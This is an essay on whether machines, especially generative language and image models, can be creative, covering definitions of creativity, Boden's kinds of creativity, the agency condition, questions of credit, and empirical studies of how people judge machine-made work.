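# Whether Machines Can Be Creative: Definitions, Recombination and the AI Effect

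## What "creative" means and how generative models work

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether a computer program that produces a poem, a picture or a proof can be creative or can only look creative. The argument is older than the electronic computer, but it has become more important in practice with the spread of generative models, systems that learn from a great many examples (their training data) and then produce new text, images or sound.

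In March 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced on X that OpenAI had trained a model that was good at creative writing, and posted a short story it had written. The prompt asked only for "a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief", according to Altman's post, which Stefan Iversen read out on the podcast Project Narrative (2025). The Guardian printed the story a day later. The novelist Jeanette Winterson found it "beautiful and moving", as The Express Tribune's *Will AI conquer literature?* (2025) reported. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Literature Is Not a Vibe*, an essay on ChatGPT and the humanities, called Winterson's case for the story's literary value unconvincing. *MFA vs. LLM*, in the newsletter countercraft, argued that nobody would have cared about the story if it had appeared in a literary magazine under a human pen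 name. The student newspaper The Hoya reviewed it more warmly in *The Singularity Creative Writing Model Attempts Metafictional Literature*, singling out the sentence where the machine narrator describes itself as "nothing if not a democracy of ghosts".

Literary prizes have faced the same problem. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that the organisers of Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award counted 491 partly AI-created entries out of 2,107 for the 2026 prize, and that three of the four winners in the general division had used AI at some stage. A French prize now proposes to honour machine-made novels, and Dancey-Downs argues in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* that this sends exactly the wrong message.

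People disagree about whether the OpenAI story is any good and, separately, about whether anything creative went into it. A reader could admire the story and still deny that the model was creative, or think it feeble and grant the model the modest creativity of a feeble student writer. Which of these positions makes sense depends on what "creative" means.

### New, valuable and perhaps surprising

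Most psychologists who define "creative" say that something is creative if it is both original and effective. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger called this the "standard definition" in 2012 and traced it to the 1950s, particularly to a 1953 paper by Morris Stein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) lists "useful", "fit" and "worthwhile" among the terms psychologists have used in place of "effective". It also notes that many readers find the same idea in Kant, who held that artistic genius requires more than originality because "there can be original nonsense".

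Under this definition, a random string of letters is not creative because it is worthless, though almost certainly new. A copy of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes also fails, since it is valuable but not new. A useful invention qualifies. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives an example from the early 1980s, when an AI program designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that earned a patent.

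Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, turned the two requirements into a formula. They score originality (O) and utility (U) from 0 to 1 and compute creativity as C = O^β × U^α, where the two weights α and β add up to 1. With equal weights this is the square root of O × U. The random string scores 1 for originality and 0 for utility, and its total is 0. The copied proof gets 0 by the opposite route. An invention with 0.9 and 0.8 comes out at about 0.85. Had Kim and Runco simply averaged the two scores, the string and the copy would each have received a respectable 0.5, and so, to use their own example, would an aeroplane built of cinder blocks. (They take the root because a plain product marks middling work too harshly: two scores of 0.5 would multiply to 0.25.)

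Kim and Runco show what happens if intention is added to the formula as another factor. They give any wholly machine-made product a 0 for intention, which makes its total 0 however good the product is. This result doesn't settle whether machines can be creative, because it follows from an assumption, the agency condition, that a creative thing must come from someone who intends what they are doing.

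Value is the harder half of the definition to pin down. Philosophers have worried about ingenious instruments of torture, which seem creative but are certainly not good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several responses. Paisley Livingston requires only that the thing be effective for its intended end, and Berys Gaut that it be good of its kind. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird would drop the value requirement altogether, since a torture device that kills its victim too quickly is bad even as a torture device but might still be creative. Most writers on machines keep some form of the requirement. It is easier to apply to a chip, which either works or doesn't, than to a story about grief. Readers disagreed about the value of such stories long before software wrote any, and that disagreement is part of the dispute over OpenAI's story.

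The British philosopher Margaret Boden (1936–2025), whose work shaped most later discussion of computers and creativity, added a third requirement, writing in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that creative ideas are "new, surprising, and valuable". Requiring surprise helps exclude cases such as the product of two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before, which is new, correct and possibly useful, but hardly creative. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) point out in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that patent law similarly requires an invention to be new, useful and not obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. But surprise depends on the observer, and Boden did not always require it; the 2009 paper defines creativity by novelty and value alone.

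Boden also thought the yes-or-no question a poor one. It is better to ask how creative an idea is, and in what way.

### Product, process and person

The word "creative" can describe a person, a process, or a product such as a design. The standard definition is about products, and those who hold it usually call a process or a person creative to the extent that creative products result. Researchers often add a fourth heading, "press", for the surroundings that influence the work and receive it. The four headings go back to Rhodes (1961), and *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad et al., 2025) uses them to sort methods of getting research ideas out of language models.

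Many disputes about machines arise because people switch between these uses. Someone argues that the OpenAI story is new and moving, that new and moving stories are creative, and that the model is therefore creative. This draws a conclusion about the producer from premises about the product. An opponent reasons from producer to product, arguing that the model has never grieved, that it therefore did nothing creative, and that the story is not creative either. Both arguments need a further premise about how products and producers are connected, and the real disagreement is about that premise.

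A prize-winning book of Slovak poems shows how hard it can be to attribute creativity. Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,108 Slovak works, then selected and lightly edited its output. The collection appeared under the name Liza Gennart and in 2021 won Slovakia's annual prize for the best original book of poetry, as Yu records. A jury can judge the poems as a product, but deciding who or what was creative would require working out how much the program, the two people who chose what to keep, and the writers of the 2,108 earlier texts each contributed.

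Franceschelli and Musolesi base their whole analysis on this difference. Functionalist creativity, in their terms, can be judged from the output, while ontological creativity concerns the process, the person and the social setting behind it. They conclude that systems built on language models already have functionalist creativity, though not in its highest forms, but lack key aspects of ontological creativity. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) argue that those who deny that machines are creative all put process first, because they want to know how something was made before they will call its maker creative.

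### Boden's distinctions

An idea can be new to the person who has it or new to everyone. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare used the image first, but it is new to the girl, and unless somebody had been feeding her the parts of it, it would be ungenerous to deny that she was being creative. Boden called this psychological novelty, and reserved historical novelty for ideas that, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had before. Every historically new idea is also psychologically new to its originator, but the reverse is not true. Newton's calculus counts as creative even if Leibniz reached it first.

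Boden thought a science of the mind should explain psychological novelty rather than historical novelty, which depends partly on accident. Boden (1994) observes in *Precis of The creative mind* that fashion, illness, floods and wars affect which ideas survive and which surviving ideas historians know about, so no psychological theory could pick out all and only the historical firsts.

The distinction also applies to generative models, but it is harder to use. The girl's case depends on her not having read the play, whereas a large language model has very probably been trained on *Macbeth* and much of the web. Nobody can tell from the output alone whether a striking phrase is new to the model or repeated from its training data. One can often ask a person whether they have seen a phrase before, but checking a model requires searching its training data, which is possible only if the data are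 open to inspection.

Boden's best-known contribution is a division of creativity into three kinds, according to how the new idea comes about.

Combinational creativity (some papers write "combinatorial") joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. A newspaper cartoonist does this by drawing a politician as a newt, and William Harvey did it by describing the heart as a pump. The combination has to have a point, because combining ideas at random produces endless new pairs, hardly any of them worth keeping.

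Exploratory creativity works within an established style of thinking, which Boden called a conceptual space. Each space has a set of elements and rules for combining them, such as the rules of chess, the sonnet or a national cuisine. A street artist who draws a new face every ten minutes is exploring a space, and sometimes finds that the style can do something the artist hadn't suspected. Boden compared this to leaving the motorway for a side road and finding a village that was already on the map.

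Transformational creativity drops or alters a rule, making possible ideas that the old rules excluded. Children do this in a small way when they get bored with a board game and decide that players may move each other's pieces. Boden's standard example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring structure for benzene. Kekulé dropped that assumption, and a whole branch of chemistry followed.

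The border between exploring and transforming is not sharp. Even a trivial rule change allows structures that were impossible before, and Boden accepts that somebody has to judge in each case whether the change is superficial or deep. Boden also considers the suggestion that transformation is just exploration at a higher level, a search through possible sets of rules, and answers that exploration keeps the rules of the space fixed while transformation changes some of them. That is true, but a critic can always redefine the space to include the rules, and then the same act counts as exploration. Claims that a machine can or cannot "transform" a field therefore depend partly on how the space is defined and how deep the change is judged to be.

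In 2009 Boden judged combination, the easiest kind of creativity for people, to be the hardest for computers. A program could pair concepts endlessly but lacked the worldly and cultural knowledge to tell an apt pair from a silly one. JAPE, one of the best systems of the day, used a network of some 30,000 units to make punning riddles good enough for a Christmas cracker, such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." Language models have since learned from text that contains much of the missing knowledge, and the order of difficulty for computers has reversed. Shahhosseini and colleagues found that current methods for generating scientific ideas tend to stay at the combinational or exploratory level, and that transformation is still hard to achieve. Franceschelli and Musolesi say much the same of AI agents, but concede that how to test for transformational creativity is an open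 and perhaps insoluble problem. Their verdict therefore rests more on an argument about how the systems work than on measurement.

Finally, Boden took apart the oldest objection to creative machines. In the nineteenth century Ada Lovelace wrote of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer then at the planning stage, that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Boden found four questions tangled up in this and called them the Lovelace questions:

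1. Can ideas from computing help us to understand human creativity?
2. Could a computer ever appear to be creative?
3. Could a computer ever appear to recognise creativity?
4. Could a computer really be creative, however impressive its performance?

Boden answered yes to the first three questions, which evidence can decide. The fourth is philosophical, and no performance by a machine can settle it, because the people who answer no would still do so however well the machine performed. Their reasons are that the creativity belongs to the programmer, that the machine is not conscious and has no values by which to judge its work, or that art is communication between human beings. In *State of the art* (2000), Boden said she sided with those who think computers can't really be creative, but her 2009 paper says that there is no clear answer.

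Boden replied that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but that this is different from doing only what the programmer could have told it to do. Harold Cohen, a painter, spent decades on a drawing program called AARON and eventually described himself as a first-class colourist and AARON as a world-class one. The gap between what programmers could specify and what their program can do is wider with generative models, whose makers write the training procedure and let the rules of style emerge from it.

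### How generative models produce text and images

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. This process easily produces wording that nobody has used before. If only three tokens are serious candidates at each step, twenty steps allow some 3.5 billion different continuations. Boden would not have called this creative, since she declined to apply the word to new sentences, which any speaker of English can produce.

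A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The sea that morning was as grey as", and the model gives "slate" a probability of 60 per cent, "steel" 30 and "porridge" 10. At temperature 1 the program uses these probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T it raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, which gives about 78, 20 and 2 per cent after rescaling. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which gives about 47, 33 and 19. Close to zero the program almost always writes "slate". At very high temperatures every token in the vocabulary becomes about equally likely, and the output approaches the random string that failed the standard definition. Raising the temperature therefore makes the output more novel but does not ensure that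 it has any value.

The probabilities come from training. In the first and longest stage, the training procedure shows the model enormous quantities of text and adjusts its billions of parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This stage rewards only imitation. Developers then usually add a shorter stage of reinforcement learning, as Franceschelli and Musolesi describe. The model produces whole answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. If an automatic check tests whether a proof is valid, a valid proof earns the reward even if no human has ever written one like it.

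So the common remark that a language model only predicts what a person would write next fits the first stage of training well, but current models less well. Franceschelli and Musolesi rely heavily on the view of these systems as probabilistic models of human language, and infer that they stay within existing ways of thinking. Yet they make an exception for models that later training has pushed away from the human pattern. How far that exception extends depends on the particular model and its training, and cannot be determined from the general description.

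Many systems now also run a language model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a piece of code. A program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The model is still predicting the next token at each step, but the text now includes test results and error messages from outside the model, so the system can try again when an attempt fails.

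Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney mostly use a different method, called diffusion. To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to pictures, in amounts ranging from slight to so much that only static remains. A neural network receives each noisy picture along with its noise level, and learns to estimate the noise that was added. After many millions of these examples, the process can run in reverse. The program starts from pure static, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats these steps, often for several dozen rounds. Large shapes tend to settle before fine detail. A written prompt steers each estimate towards, for example, a harbour rather than a horse, and different starting static produces a different harbour. The program does not look up a stored picture and alter it, although a network may have learned some training images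 so thoroughly that it reproduces them.

As generative models improve, people may also change their criteria for creativity. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligent, creative or distinctively human once machines have it.

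## The view that only an intentional agent can be creative

The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines someone who walks through an artist's studio and knocks over a set of paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original picture. Gaut says this person has not been creative, because the picture was pure luck. Yet the picture is new and valuable, which is all that the standard definition requires. Gaut concludes that the definition is incomplete, and that creativity also depends on how the thing came about.

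The spilled paint could fail to count as creative because it lacks agency, or because it is unreliable, since you could knock over paints every day for a year without getting another good picture. Gaut also considers oysters that make pearls, trees that grow elegant canopies of leaves and movements of the earth's crust that produce diamonds. Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, endorses Gaut's verdict that none of these is creative either. The tree, at least, does the same thing every spring without relying on luck, so unreliability can't explain the verdict in its case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a snowboarder whose tracks, unknown to the snowboarder, form a pleasing pattern when viewed from high above. The snowboarder is acting on purpose but doesn't intend the pattern. If all these verdicts are right, creativity requires intention, as the agency condition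 states.

Generative models such as ChatGPT can write a sonnet whenever they are asked, so the sonnets are not accidents. But Brainard points out that something can be non-accidental without being intentional. A houseplant's growth towards the window, for example, is neither accidental nor intended. Helliwell sets out the rest of the argument in *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, while doubting that it is as straightforward as it looks. Agency is the capacity for intentional action, intentional action seems to require mental states, and it is hard to see how a machine could have those.

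### Sunsets, *Guernica* and praise

The philosophers Paul and Stokes, who also wrote the Stanford entry, give the fullest defence of the agency condition in *Attributing Creativity*. They argue that calling a sunset creative would sound like nonsense, however lovely the sunset, because no agent made it. In their view, someone who says that *Guernica* is creative but that no one is responsible for it has misunderstood the word, and so has anyone who calls the special theory of relativity creative but says Einstein deserves no credit for it.

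Paul and Stokes explain these reactions by saying that "creative" is a word of praise. Praise is fitting only for those who are responsible for what they did, and nobody is responsible for something that no agent made intentionally. On this view, anyone who thinks it silly to blame a model for a bad poem should find it just as silly to praise the model for a good one.

Paul and Stokes also argue from how people defend calling something creative. In their example, Maggie says that *White Light*, one of Jackson Pollock's action paintings, is creative, and Phil asks why. Maggie could list new features of the picture, but Paul and Stokes think she is more likely to describe how Pollock made it. He laid a giant canvas on the floor, dripped and threw paint from sticks and trowels, and wanted his own gestures to be part of the work. If those are her reasons, she was judging how the painting was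 made, even though she seemed to be judging the painting itself.

Finally, Paul and Stokes describe two imaginary worlds. In one, beautiful objects and useful tools appear whenever anybody needs them. In the other, the inhabitants produce such things by instinct, as easily as we breathe. Paul and Stokes hold that neither world contains any creativity. They don't think any of these arguments is conclusive alone, but they think the arguments together make a strong case.

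Maggie's answer is natural, but it shows only that people care about the process, not that the process has to be intentional. The *Guernica* sentence sounds wrong at least partly because everyone knows that Picasso painted it. The praise argument leaves out the difference between crediting a person and saying that a thing is good. People praise a wine or a view without holding it responsible for anything, and calling a song creative might be the same kind of praise. Defenders can answer that people use "creative" more like "courageous" than like "delicious", and the sunset sentence suggests this, but not everyone hears such sentences as they do. The psychologist Rudolf Arnheim called the arrangement of a tree's branches creative, and Currie and Turner, in *Creativity Without Agency*, use examples from evolution to explore how there could be creativity without an agent who deserves praise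 or blame.

The world of instinctive makers is the imaginary world most relevant to machines, and the verdict on it is the least secure. If its people produced an endless series of symphonies and vaccines, each different from the last, a visitor might well call them wildly creative and attribute their lack of deliberation to an odd psychology.

Usage may also be changing. Pearson and colleagues counted how often the phrase "creative AI" appears in Google's digitised books and a large collection of online news, and compared it with "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". In the books it rose sharply from about 2017. They concede that some of these writers may have been denying that AI is creative. "Creative AI" can also simply mean AI for creative work, in the sense that a painter's brushes are creative tools, a use of the word that Brainard notes. The counts are therefore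 weak evidence of how many people think a program is creative. But they do make it riskier to rest the agency condition on intuitions about what sounds like nonsense, since most of those intuitions date from a time when only people wrote poems.

### Flair, imagination and curiosity

Most defenders of the agency condition require more than intention alone. Gaut calls the rest flair, which has four parts. The maker must have a relevant purpose, which the person who spilled the paint did not. The maker must also have some understanding or skill, which rules out mechanically trying every possible combination. If there are rules, the maker must use judgement in applying them, which someone painting by numbers doesn't need to do. Finally, the maker must be able to evaluate the work in hand. Gaut's example of a maker who lacks this ability is a chimpanzee that would keep adding paint forever if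 a trainer didn't take the picture away at a good moment. Gaut allows luck, provided the maker exploits it skilfully.

Gaut applied the point about mechanical search to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and called it "the epitome of an uncreative way to play chess". This objection doesn't apply to image generators because they don't work through a list of possibilities, as Helliwell observes in *Can AI Create with flair?*. The requirement of understanding is harder for a machine to meet. Helliwell answers that Gaut sometimes asks only for "understanding or skill", and that skill may be enough. Gaut describes a skill as an ability that not everyone has, that counts as an accomplishment, and that one can practise and learn. Image generators learn from their training data, some of them improve with repeated attempts, and most programs can't do what they do.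 Whether an image generator is "accomplished" is more doubtful, because that depends on whether we are willing to credit a machine, which is the original question.

The philosopher Amy Kind holds that creativity requires imagination, and Pearson and colleagues list Kind among those who use such a condition to exclude machines. Whether it excludes them depends on what imagining is. Programs presumably don't imagine if that means having mental images, but some may if it means working through situations that have not happened. The Stanford entry cites Marta Halina's argument that the program AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, does something like this when it plays out hypothetical games before choosing a move.

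Brainard argues that creativity also requires curiosity, and begins by comparing two carpenters. One borrows a book of plans, picks an ornate dollhouse and follows every step. The other starts with a vague idea and works out the rest by trying things and changing them to taste. Both build a beautiful dollhouse, but only the carpenter who improvised was creative. To explain why, Brainard uses Gaut's principle that people who are being creative can't know in advance precisely what they will make and how they will make it. Creative work is therefore a way of finding something out. In *What is Creativity?*, Brainard develops this idea into a general account of creativity as a kind of successful exploration that only agents can achieve. Brainard thinks it would be very surprising if the agency that creativity requires had nothing to do with the discovery it yields, and concludes that the creative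 person must be seeking the discovery and so must be curious, since curiosity is the desire to find things out.

That last step is too quick. People can find things out while pursuing something else. The Stanford entry mentions Paul MacCready, who said he took up the problem of human-powered flight because he needed the prize money to pay off his debts. He may have been curious as well, but his prize-winning 1977 aircraft would still be creative even if he wasn't.

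Brainard argues that language models are not curious, because they pursue nothing until told to and it doesn't matter to them whether they learn anything. The evidence includes an exchange from May 2023 in which ChatGPT said that it had no preferences. The exchange is poor evidence either way, because developers train models in how to describe themselves, and a model trained differently might have said that it loved knowledge.

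In 2023 Runco, one of the two psychologists who named the standard definition, called the output of AI "pseudo-creativity", meaning that it resembles creative work but has no intention behind it. Some people call such output creative because they don't check whether there was an intention, and others because they read one into the machine. The term is a useful label for the position, but it adds no argument because, like the zero for intention in Kim and Runco's formula, it presupposes the agency condition.

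Thomson-Jones (2026) argues in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence* that rule-bound work is creative only when it involves agency. The oldest objection to creative computers is that they only follow rules. Following rules does not alone rule out creativity, because artists often do creative work under rules they set themselves. Georges Perec, for example, wrote a novel without the letter *e*. But a generative model follows rules for modelling certain functions of agency, and modelling agency does not give a system agency.

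Whether this is right depends on what agency is. A computer model of a storm produces no rain, but a computer model of someone adding up a bill does add up the bill. If agency is like the storm, no improvement to a model of an agent will make it an agent. If agency consists of pursuing goals and adjusting one's actions to reach them, a good enough model of an agent would be one. Thomson-Jones takes the first view, and people who disagree about machine creativity often disagree first about what agency is.

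### Who gets the credit

In 1843, Lovelace remarked that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. Many readers have taken this to mean that a machine's programmers put in whatever comes out of it, and so deserve the credit. Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, show the reader a set of striking images by an unnamed artist and then reveal that the artist is a program. They expect most people to go on admiring the images and to credit the programmers, and perhaps the writers of the prompts, but to be reluctant to credit the program.

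Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the Turing test. He responded to the claim that machines never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of something they were taught. He rejected the claim that machines never surprise us because they frequently surprised him, often when he had been hasty in working out what they would do. A programmer can write every line of a program without knowing what it will print. Turing suspected that the claim about surprise rested on the mistaken idea that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

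Surprising someone who has calculated hastily is a low standard for a machine to meet, and in 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a higher one, the Lovelace Test. A program passes if it produces something through a repeatable process rather than a hardware fault, and if neither its designers nor anyone else with their knowledge and resources can explain how it did so. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built a program called BRUTUS that wrote short stories about betrayal. It failed the test because they knew exactly how it put a story together.

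The test is awkward to apply to a large language model. Its engineers can explain in general how it wrote a line about grief, since training set the probabilities and the program drew from them, but they usually can't explain why it wrote that line and not another. If the general explanation is enough, the model fails. If the test requires an explanation of the particular line, the model passes, but so do many neural networks that nobody would call creative, such as those that read postcodes on envelopes. An unchanged model could also pass this year and fail next year because researchers had learned to trace its workings. The test measures how much the designers understand, and it is unclear why a program's creativity should depend on that.

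Pearson and colleagues use the designers' ignorance differently, to argue against giving the credit to humans. The programmers of an image generator did not foresee the picture that a particular user gets. The user supplied only a short prompt, which some services have a language model rewrite. Programs were surprising their makers long before generative models. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that were supposed to learn to walk, scoring each on its average speed over the ground in ten seconds. Some of the best scorers grew tall and rigid and gained their speed by falling over.

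This reply is weaker than it looks, because on Gaut's principle human creators don't foresee exactly what they will make either. If a lack of foresight disqualified programmers, it would also disqualify the carpenter who improvised. The difference is that the carpenter judged and adjusted the dollhouse while making it. By that measure, the human share of the credit varies a great deal. A user who types one line and accepts the first picture has done very little, while the two people behind the prize-winning Slovak poems did much more. Allison Parrish, a poet and programmer whom Brainard quotes, writes code that produces poems and publishes them under one name, just as a Pollock painting isn't credited to both Pollock and a paint can. Sole credit seems fair when the poet wrote the code, but it is much less plausible for someone using a company's model that millions of other people also use.

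A model could not exist without the people who wrote its training data, but they took no part in making any particular output, and many died before the first computer was built. Brainard tried to find someone to credit for a sonnet about cheese that ChatGPT wrote in May 2023 ("Oh, cheese, thou art a culinary art"). The engineers contributed, as did the people whose feedback helped to train the model, the great sonneteers it presumably learned from, and Brainard, who thought a sonnet about cheese would be funny, but none of them seems responsible for the sonnet.

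Brainard doesn't think ChatGPT is responsible for the sonnet either, and draws on two accounts of responsibility to explain why. Gary Watson holds that an action is attributable to someone if it discloses what they stand for, and it would be odd to conclude from the sonnet that ChatGPT stands for cheese. Susan Wolf holds that praise and blame fit only those who can perceive and appreciate the world as we do. If astigmatism had prevented El Greco from seeing how elongated his figures were, Wolf thinks, we should judge him differently, even though he painted them intentionally. ChatGPT can't taste cheese at all, so it falls much further short of Wolf's condition than El Greco would have. On this view, the sonnet is new and mildly funny, but nobody was creative in making it. The position is consistent, but someone can reject it without proving that ChatGPT deserves praise, by denying that being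 creative and deserving praise always go together.

### Agency without a plan or a mind

Artists often don't know what they are going to make. Picasso reportedly said that you have to begin drawing to know what you are going to draw, and Pollock claimed to paint in a kind of trance, leaving footprints and cigarette ends behind. Pearson and colleagues report that both Boden and the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan have used this point against the agency condition. If creativity required a conscious plan for the finished work, much celebrated art would not count as creative.

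Defenders can reply that they never required the artist to have a plan. Brainard borrows Monroe Beardsley's description of the creative process, which begins with the thought "I may be on to something here" and ends with the thought "it is finished". In between, the artist accepts or rejects each new idea according to how it fits with what is already there. Pollock meets this description even if he painted in a trance. Paul and Stokes remark that photographs of him at work show him squinting at the canvas with a furrowed brow.

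This is a good reply, but it makes the condition easier for machines to meet. When Brainard wrote in 2023, Microsoft researchers had found that GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had no equivalent of a scratchpad for intermediate steps and did not critically review its answers unless a user prompted it to. Brainard took this as a reason to deny that it worked in anything like Beardsley's way. That reason no longer holds, because many current models write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer. Those that run in a loop can also plan a task and keep revising their attempts over long pieces of work.

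Suppose, then, that agency required only pursuing an end, judging one's own work along the way and changing course when it goes badly. Present systems meet this weaker condition in programming and mathematics, where a test or a proof checker tells them whether an attempt has worked. Fiction is less clear. A model can redraft a story, but it has little except its own judgement to tell it whether the new draft is better. (Most novelists are in the same position at two in the morning, but they have better grounds for trusting their judgement, or at least their readers think so.)

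On the stricter view, these systems lack goals of their own. Brainard cites Elena Popa's argument that AI systems can pursue goals but cannot set them, and ChatGPT would indeed not have taken up cheese unprompted. A system working on a long task does set itself smaller goals, such as proving a lemma or testing a guess about where a bug lies, but these all serve a task that came from outside. Human artists also take on tasks from others, as when a pope commissioned the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel. Still, a painter can come to care about a commission, or turn it down, and critics ultimately find that AI systems lack this capacity to care. The Stanford entry observes that programs do not seem to "give a damn", a phrase it borrows from the philosopher John Haugeland.

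Some computer scientists have treated this as a design problem. In *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017) noted that a creative program generally can't explain why it creates without referring to its designer's values and goals. They proposed a minimal model of intentional creative agency that is not based on human beings.

Whether any such model could be enough depends on whether agency requires consciousness. Many who defend the agency condition take intentional agency to mean acting on goals that one consciously represents and desires. Others follow Daniel Dennett, who held that we ascribe intentions to people without direct knowledge of their mental states, because doing so helps us predict what they will do. On this view, if ascribing intentions to a program works in the same way, it is equally justified, and goal-directed behaviour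 is enough for agency with or without consciousness. According to Pearson and colleagues, the philosopher Tom McClelland (2026) finds a "dialectical stalemate" here. Advocates of machine creativity can easily say that agency doesn't require consciousness, opponents can keep insisting that it does, and neither side has given the other a reason to change its view. More evidence about what models can do won't break the stalemate, since the two sides could agree about all of it. Pearson and colleagues try to avoid the stalemate by dropping the agency condition and grounding creativity in an ability instead.

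### What people respond to when they judge

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what people would ordinarily say, so it matters how people actually judge. In a 2022 survey by Caterina Moruzzi, people rated artificial agents well below humans for both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to rise and fall together. This could be because people treat agency as a requirement for creativity, or because people who are impressed by a machine rate it higher on everything. As Pearson and colleagues observe, the survey does not show that people ascribe agency first and creativity afterwards. They also cite a 2025 survey in which most people in the United States did not believe AI was conscious, which makes it less likely that everyone who calls a program creative thinks it is conscious.

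Experiments can test whether seeing how a work is made changes how creative people think it is. In a study described in Neuroscience News' *Seeing Is Believing*, Niki Pennanen and colleagues showed people still lifes drawn by robots and told them that AI drove the robots. But the robots were reproducing drawings that the researchers had commissioned from a human artist, which kept the drawings identical while the researchers varied how much of the process people saw. Participants first rated the finished drawings alone, then rated them after also seeing a video of the lines appearing on the page with no robot in view, and finally after seeing the robot at work as well. Across two experiments, with 30 and 60 participants, creativity ratings rose as people saw more. The robot's shape made no significant difference, although one robot was a sleek arm and the other a more mechanical-looking plotter.

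If people judged creativity from the product alone, the same drawing should have received much the same rating each time. This result therefore supports Paul and Stokes's claim that judgements about products take in the process too. It gives less support to the agency condition. Participants watched a machine copy somebody else's drawing, which by Gaut's standards is no better than painting by numbers, and they gave it more credit for creativity than when they had seen only the result. The researchers' exploratory analyses suggest that the ratings may also have been affected by other factors, including how likeable people found the robot and how much experience they had with robotics and AI. Christian Guckelsberger, the study's senior author, has asked whether people judge one another's creativity in the same way.

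## The view that reliably making new and valuable things is enough

The volunteers gave a drawing more credit after watching a robot make it, but the psychologist Teresa Amabile wrote in 2020 that "judges of creativity shouldn't need to know where a product came from" (quoted in Pearson, Dennis and Cheong's 2026 paper *Creativity in the Age of AI*, another version of their *Creativity Reconsidered*). In Amabile's version of this "product view", if judges see something as new for its field and suited to some task or problem, we have to accept their judgement. Monroe Beardsley held a similar view, although Brainard borrowed his description of the artist's process. Beardsley located creativity in the work as its audience experiences it, not in whatever happened before the work existed.

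On the product view, whatever makes new and valuable things is creative. Some generative models make such things, so they count as creative. Langland-Hassan starts from much the same idea in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2023 he asked GPT-4 for a twelve-line poem about whether AI is creative, and got one that begins "In silicon and code, a spark ignites". He concedes that a professional poet would probably think it quite bad, but he wouldn't be eager to have his own efforts judged against it. He asks only whether AI is creative in the sense in which we call an ordinary adult quite creative.

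Luck is a problem for the product view. If spilled paint happens to form a new and beautiful picture, the view counts that picture as creative. If whatever makes creative things is itself creative, then the person who knocked over the paint is creative too. A defender can consistently call the picture creative without saying whether the person is, but that leaves open the question most people have about machines, which is whether the model itself is creative and not only its best sonnet.

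The same difficulty arises whenever someone presents only a machine's best work. If a program produces something good by chance once in every thousand attempts, the probability of at least one good result in 5,000 attempts is above 99 per cent. Anyone who sees only the best result learns almost nothing about the program, and the person who looked through the other 4,999 may deserve most of the credit. Three good results from three attempts would be much stronger evidence, since chance alone would produce them once in a billion such trials.

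### Tuned guitars and trained networks

Several philosophers have tried to exclude accidents without requiring intention. Langland-Hassan compares a trained neural network to a guitar whose strings are tuned to an open chord. If you strum the guitar, the notes harmonise, and this is no accident even if you can't play and had no chord in mind. Training similarly adjusts the network's millions of parameters, so the activity that then spreads through it is very far from accidental, although it need not result from anyone's intention.

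Langland-Hassan thinks genes and experience tune people in the same way. Neil Young has said he writes songs until he notices himself trying to think, then quits, and starts again when another idea comes out of nowhere. On this account, Young's history has made him a distinctive songwriter, and his songs can come from that history without being intended or lucky. Defenders of the agency condition can answer that Young sits down to write songs, and that quitting when he starts to think is a deliberate policy.

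The guitar example also shows that tuning is not enough for creativity, since a tuned guitar harmonises reliably but nobody calls it creative. Someone else tuned it, which recalls the old complaint that a machine's creativity belongs to its programmers. Langland-Hassan replies that a person who writes explicit if-then rules must already have the interesting results in mind, whereas nobody gives a trained network its rules, and its makers may never be able to state the rules it ends up with. But the guitar also plays the same chord every time, so an account of creativity has to require variety as well as reliability to distinguish a songwriter from a guitar.

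### An ability in place of an intention

Pearson and colleagues treat creativity as an ability. On their account, a system is creative if it can produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not by chance. A thing is creative if it is new and valuable and comes from such a system. The person who knocked over the paints could not repeat the result, so neither the person nor the picture is creative. We can reach this verdict without knowing what the person intended.

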